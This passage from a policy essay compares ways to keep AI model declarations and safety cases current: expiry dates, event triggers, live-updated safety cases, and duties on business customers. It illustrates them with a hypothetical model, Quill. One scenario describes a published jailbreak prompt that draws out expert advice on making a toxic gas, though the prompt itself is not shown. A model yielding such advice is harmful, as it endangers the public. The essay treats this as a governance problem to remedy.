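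Expiry has an advantage over a duty to review because an expired declaration becomes invalid without anyone having to act. If a company ignores a duty to review, its old declaration stays in force until a regulator objects. Ten years would be far too long for a frontier model, but a short period could leave a hospital without software it relies on if a supplier files late. A gentler version would let existing customers continue but stop the developer from accepting new ones.

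### Safety cases that change with the evidence

Nuclear plant operators and aircraft makers often use safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends that AI developers use them too. The reader of a safety case should assume that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. A safety case must also specify its scope, including who will have access to the model and with which safeguards. This scope resembles a declared intended use, except that the developer has to show why the model is safe within it.

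In one sketch, Buhl and colleagues include an allowance for a year of expected gains after release from better prompts and scaffolds, and some further training. If actual gains exceed the allowance, the developer has to prepare a new safety case. In effect, the declaration expires, and it expires sooner if people get more out of the model than the developer expected.

Cârlan and colleagues (2024) proposed automating part of this work by linking the claims in a safety case to live measurements, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a developer claims that its model can't carry out long hacking attacks, citing a success rate below 20% on a set of test attacks. If the rate is 35% the next month, the software marks the claim as unsupported, along with every conclusion that depends on it, such as the decision to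 sell the model to anyone with an account. People then decide what to do.

This would be a large improvement on a document that nobody reopens, but it works only for things that someone measures. Critics say that safety cases give a false sense of assurance. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. A regulator would also need experts who can find the flaw in a long technical argument written by people who know the model better.

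### Comparing the designs

| Design | Trigger | Who decides | Deadline | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed review date | The calendar | Developer | Every six months for some models under the Code | A change just after a review goes unnoticed |
| Event trigger | A listed change or discovery | Developer | "Reasonable" time in the Code, 3 to 12 months in REACH | The developer doesn't notice the event or plays it down |
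| Expiry | A date, or a used-up allowance for progress | The rule itself, then whoever approves the renewal | Set in advance | Renewal becomes routine, or customers lose a product they need |
| Pre-approved changes | A planned change passes its tests | Regulator, in advance | None for changes within the plan | Nobody planned for the change that matters |
| Updated safety case | New evidence undermines a claim | Developer and reviewer | As soon as the measurement changes, if the system is automated | Nobody measures the ability in question |
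| Duty on users | A use outside the supplier's conditions | Business customer | Before the use, or six months in some cases | Customers with the riskiest uses keep quiet |

The designs fail for different reasons, so combining them makes sense. The Code already pairs event triggers with a fixed date. It would be stronger if it also set a deadline, in days, for revising a Model Report after a discovery and required business customers to report sensitive uses. Pre-approved changes, which work well for devices with one narrow purpose, would add less.

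### What can follow a revision

A developer that corrects its declaration often has to do more than change the text. A new warning is enough when users can manage the risk themselves. For example, a doctor who knows that a transcription tool sometimes invents sentences can check the note against the recording, if the tool saves the recording. But a warning that a model can hack does not stop hackers from using it, and may even attract them.

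If a dangerous ability also has legitimate uses, the developer can restrict access to vetted customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or add filters. If the new use is valuable, someone can test the product for that use and declare it. Withdrawal is the most disruptive remedy. Under the Code, a developer whose model's systemic risks are no longer acceptable, or soon won't be, must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. It must also add safeguards and reassess the risks before proceeding.

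Speed often matters more than the order of these steps. A developer can switch on a filter in an afternoon, then spend the following month rewriting the risk assessment.

### One model, four events

Suppose a large American developer offers a model called Quill and declares that it is intended for writing and coding. People use it through the developer's own servers. Quill is large enough to fall under SB 53 and the EU's rules on systemic risk, and the developer has signed the Code. The usage policy forbids hacking but doesn't mention medicine.

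In March, the developer gives Quill a web browser and a command line, and Quill's score on a hacking test rises from 30% to 55%. The Model Report had called the risk acceptable on the basis that the score would stay below 45%, so the developer has to update the report, arguably before release. SB 53 is unclear about new tools. The declared use, "writing and coding", is still accurate, but the developer should probably limit the command line to vetted customers until it has better safeguards in place.

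In May, a researcher publishes a prompt that gets Quill to give expert advice on making a toxic gas. Nobody has changed the model, so SB 53 requires no new report, but the Code probably requires an updated Model Report. REACH's six months would be far too long here. The developer should block the prompt at once, look for variations of it, and then correct the report.

In July, another company builds Quill into software that decides which emergency patients doctors should see first. To sell it, this vendor would probably need FDA review in the United States and certification under medical device law in the EU. Emergency triage is also on the AI Act's high-risk list, so once the rules for high-risk systems start, the vendor will need a conformity assessment and a written agreement with Quill's developer. Until then, the vendor may have no duty to tell the developer how it is using Quill.

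In September, the developer studies a sample of conversations, and its classifier labels 8% of them as medical. That figure needs correcting before anyone acts on it. Suppose the classifier recognises 90% of medical conversations but also mislabels 3% of the others. If *p* is the true share, then:

0.9*p* + 0.03(1 − *p*) = 0.08, so *p* ≈ 0.057

The true share of medical conversations is about 5.7%, and roughly a third of the conversations labelled medical are about something else. But if people have 50 million conversations with Quill every week, nearly three million are medical. If 1% of those contain dangerous advice, that is almost 30,000 a week.

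Few rules require the developer to respond. Combined with other evidence, the figure could help the FDA argue that Quill is a medical device. If an injured user sued, it would also make it harder for the developer to claim that medical use was unforeseeable.

The developer has a legal reason not to update its declaration, because adding "answering health questions" to Quill's declared uses would give the FDA a much stronger argument that Quill is a medical device. Stating that nobody has tested Quill for medical use would be honest and legally safer, but millions of people would probably keep asking it health questions. The most useful response is to test Quill on the medical questions people ask most often, fix the dangerous answers, and direct people with urgent symptoms to emergency services.

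The table shows what each regime requires, who must do it and how quickly. "Gap" means the event is relevant to what the regime covers, but the regime sets no clear duty or deadline.

| Event | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 | AI Act high-risk rules | Medical device law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools raise hacking scores | Developer updates the Model Report, before release if it changed the model | Gap: unclear whether the developer needs a new report | Not relevant | Not relevant |
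| Prompt reveals a dangerous ability | Developer updates the report. Gap: no fixed number of days | Gap: no new report | Not relevant | Not relevant |
| Vendor sells Quill for triage | Developer updates the report only if systemic risk is affected | No new report | Vendor completes an assessment before sale. Gap: not until December 2027 at the earliest | Vendor probably needs FDA review and EU certification before sale |
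| 8% of conversations labelled medical | Developer updates the report only if systemic risk is affected | No new report | Gap: probably no duty, because the developer never offered Quill for high-risk uses | Gap: possible evidence for the FDA, but no duty to update and no deadline |

The vendor has the clearest duties because it is about to sell a product for a named purpose. Discoveries about an existing product are harder for the law to handle because no sale or release gives a regulator an obvious moment to step in.

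### Paperwork, privacy and published weights

Critics say frequent updates produce documents nobody reads, and ECHA's record gives them some support. Between 2009 and 2024, it checked 15,500 registrations, or 23% of the total, according to the National Law Review's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025). The AI Office has far fewer documents to check because only a few companies make models with systemic risk. It could read every Model Report if it had enough qualified staff.

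A customer that uses six models won't reread six long system cards every month. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system card that keeps a running record of safety problems and fixes. Each problem would have its own identifier, as software security flaws already do. The paper also proposes making more of the card machine-readable. A hospital's software could then alert staff only when a change affected medical use. This would work only if developers used the same format, which they don't do now.

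Monitoring use threatens privacy, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers. But a developer can learn how people use its model without having staff read their messages. Chatterji and colleagues classified conversations with an automated pipeline. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that when they linked usage to occupations, they saw results only for groups of at least 100 users.

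But that protection would also hide a new use by a small group, such as 40 nurses who started using a chatbot to sort patients. Catching an attacker requires even more intrusion, because a person or an automated system has to examine individual conversations. A developer should therefore keep the search for attackers separate from the work of keeping the declaration accurate, and not use the latter to justify storing everything. Requiring business customers to report new uses would also reduce the need to monitor them.

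Published weights are the hardest case because, as Chae and colleagues point out, developers often have no practical way to detect or remedy what others do with them. A site such as Hugging Face could show a warning or stop offering the model, but a revised declaration helps only people willing to follow it.

The developer therefore has to do most of the work before publishing the weights. It should test the model with the best available tools and with further training, since others will try both. The Code also lists the precaution of offering hosted access first and publishing the weights later, if at all. The allowance for progress has to be much larger for published weights, because it must last as long as people keep using the copies. A year's worth may be enough for a hosted model, since the developer can restrict the model when the allowance runs out.
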